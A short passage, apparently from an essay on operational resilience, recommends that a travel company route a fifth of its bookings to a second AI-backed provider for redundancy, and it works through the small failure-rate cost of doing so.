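They also point to the value of redundancy and of dividing markets into separate parts, so that one failure doesn't spread to the rest. A travel company could apply this by regularly sending a fifth of its bookings to a second provider. If that provider succeeds 85 percent of the time and B 90 percent, the company would have one extra failure per hundred bookings, but it would also have an alternative whose work it already knows. It should first check that the second provider does not depend on the same language model as B.
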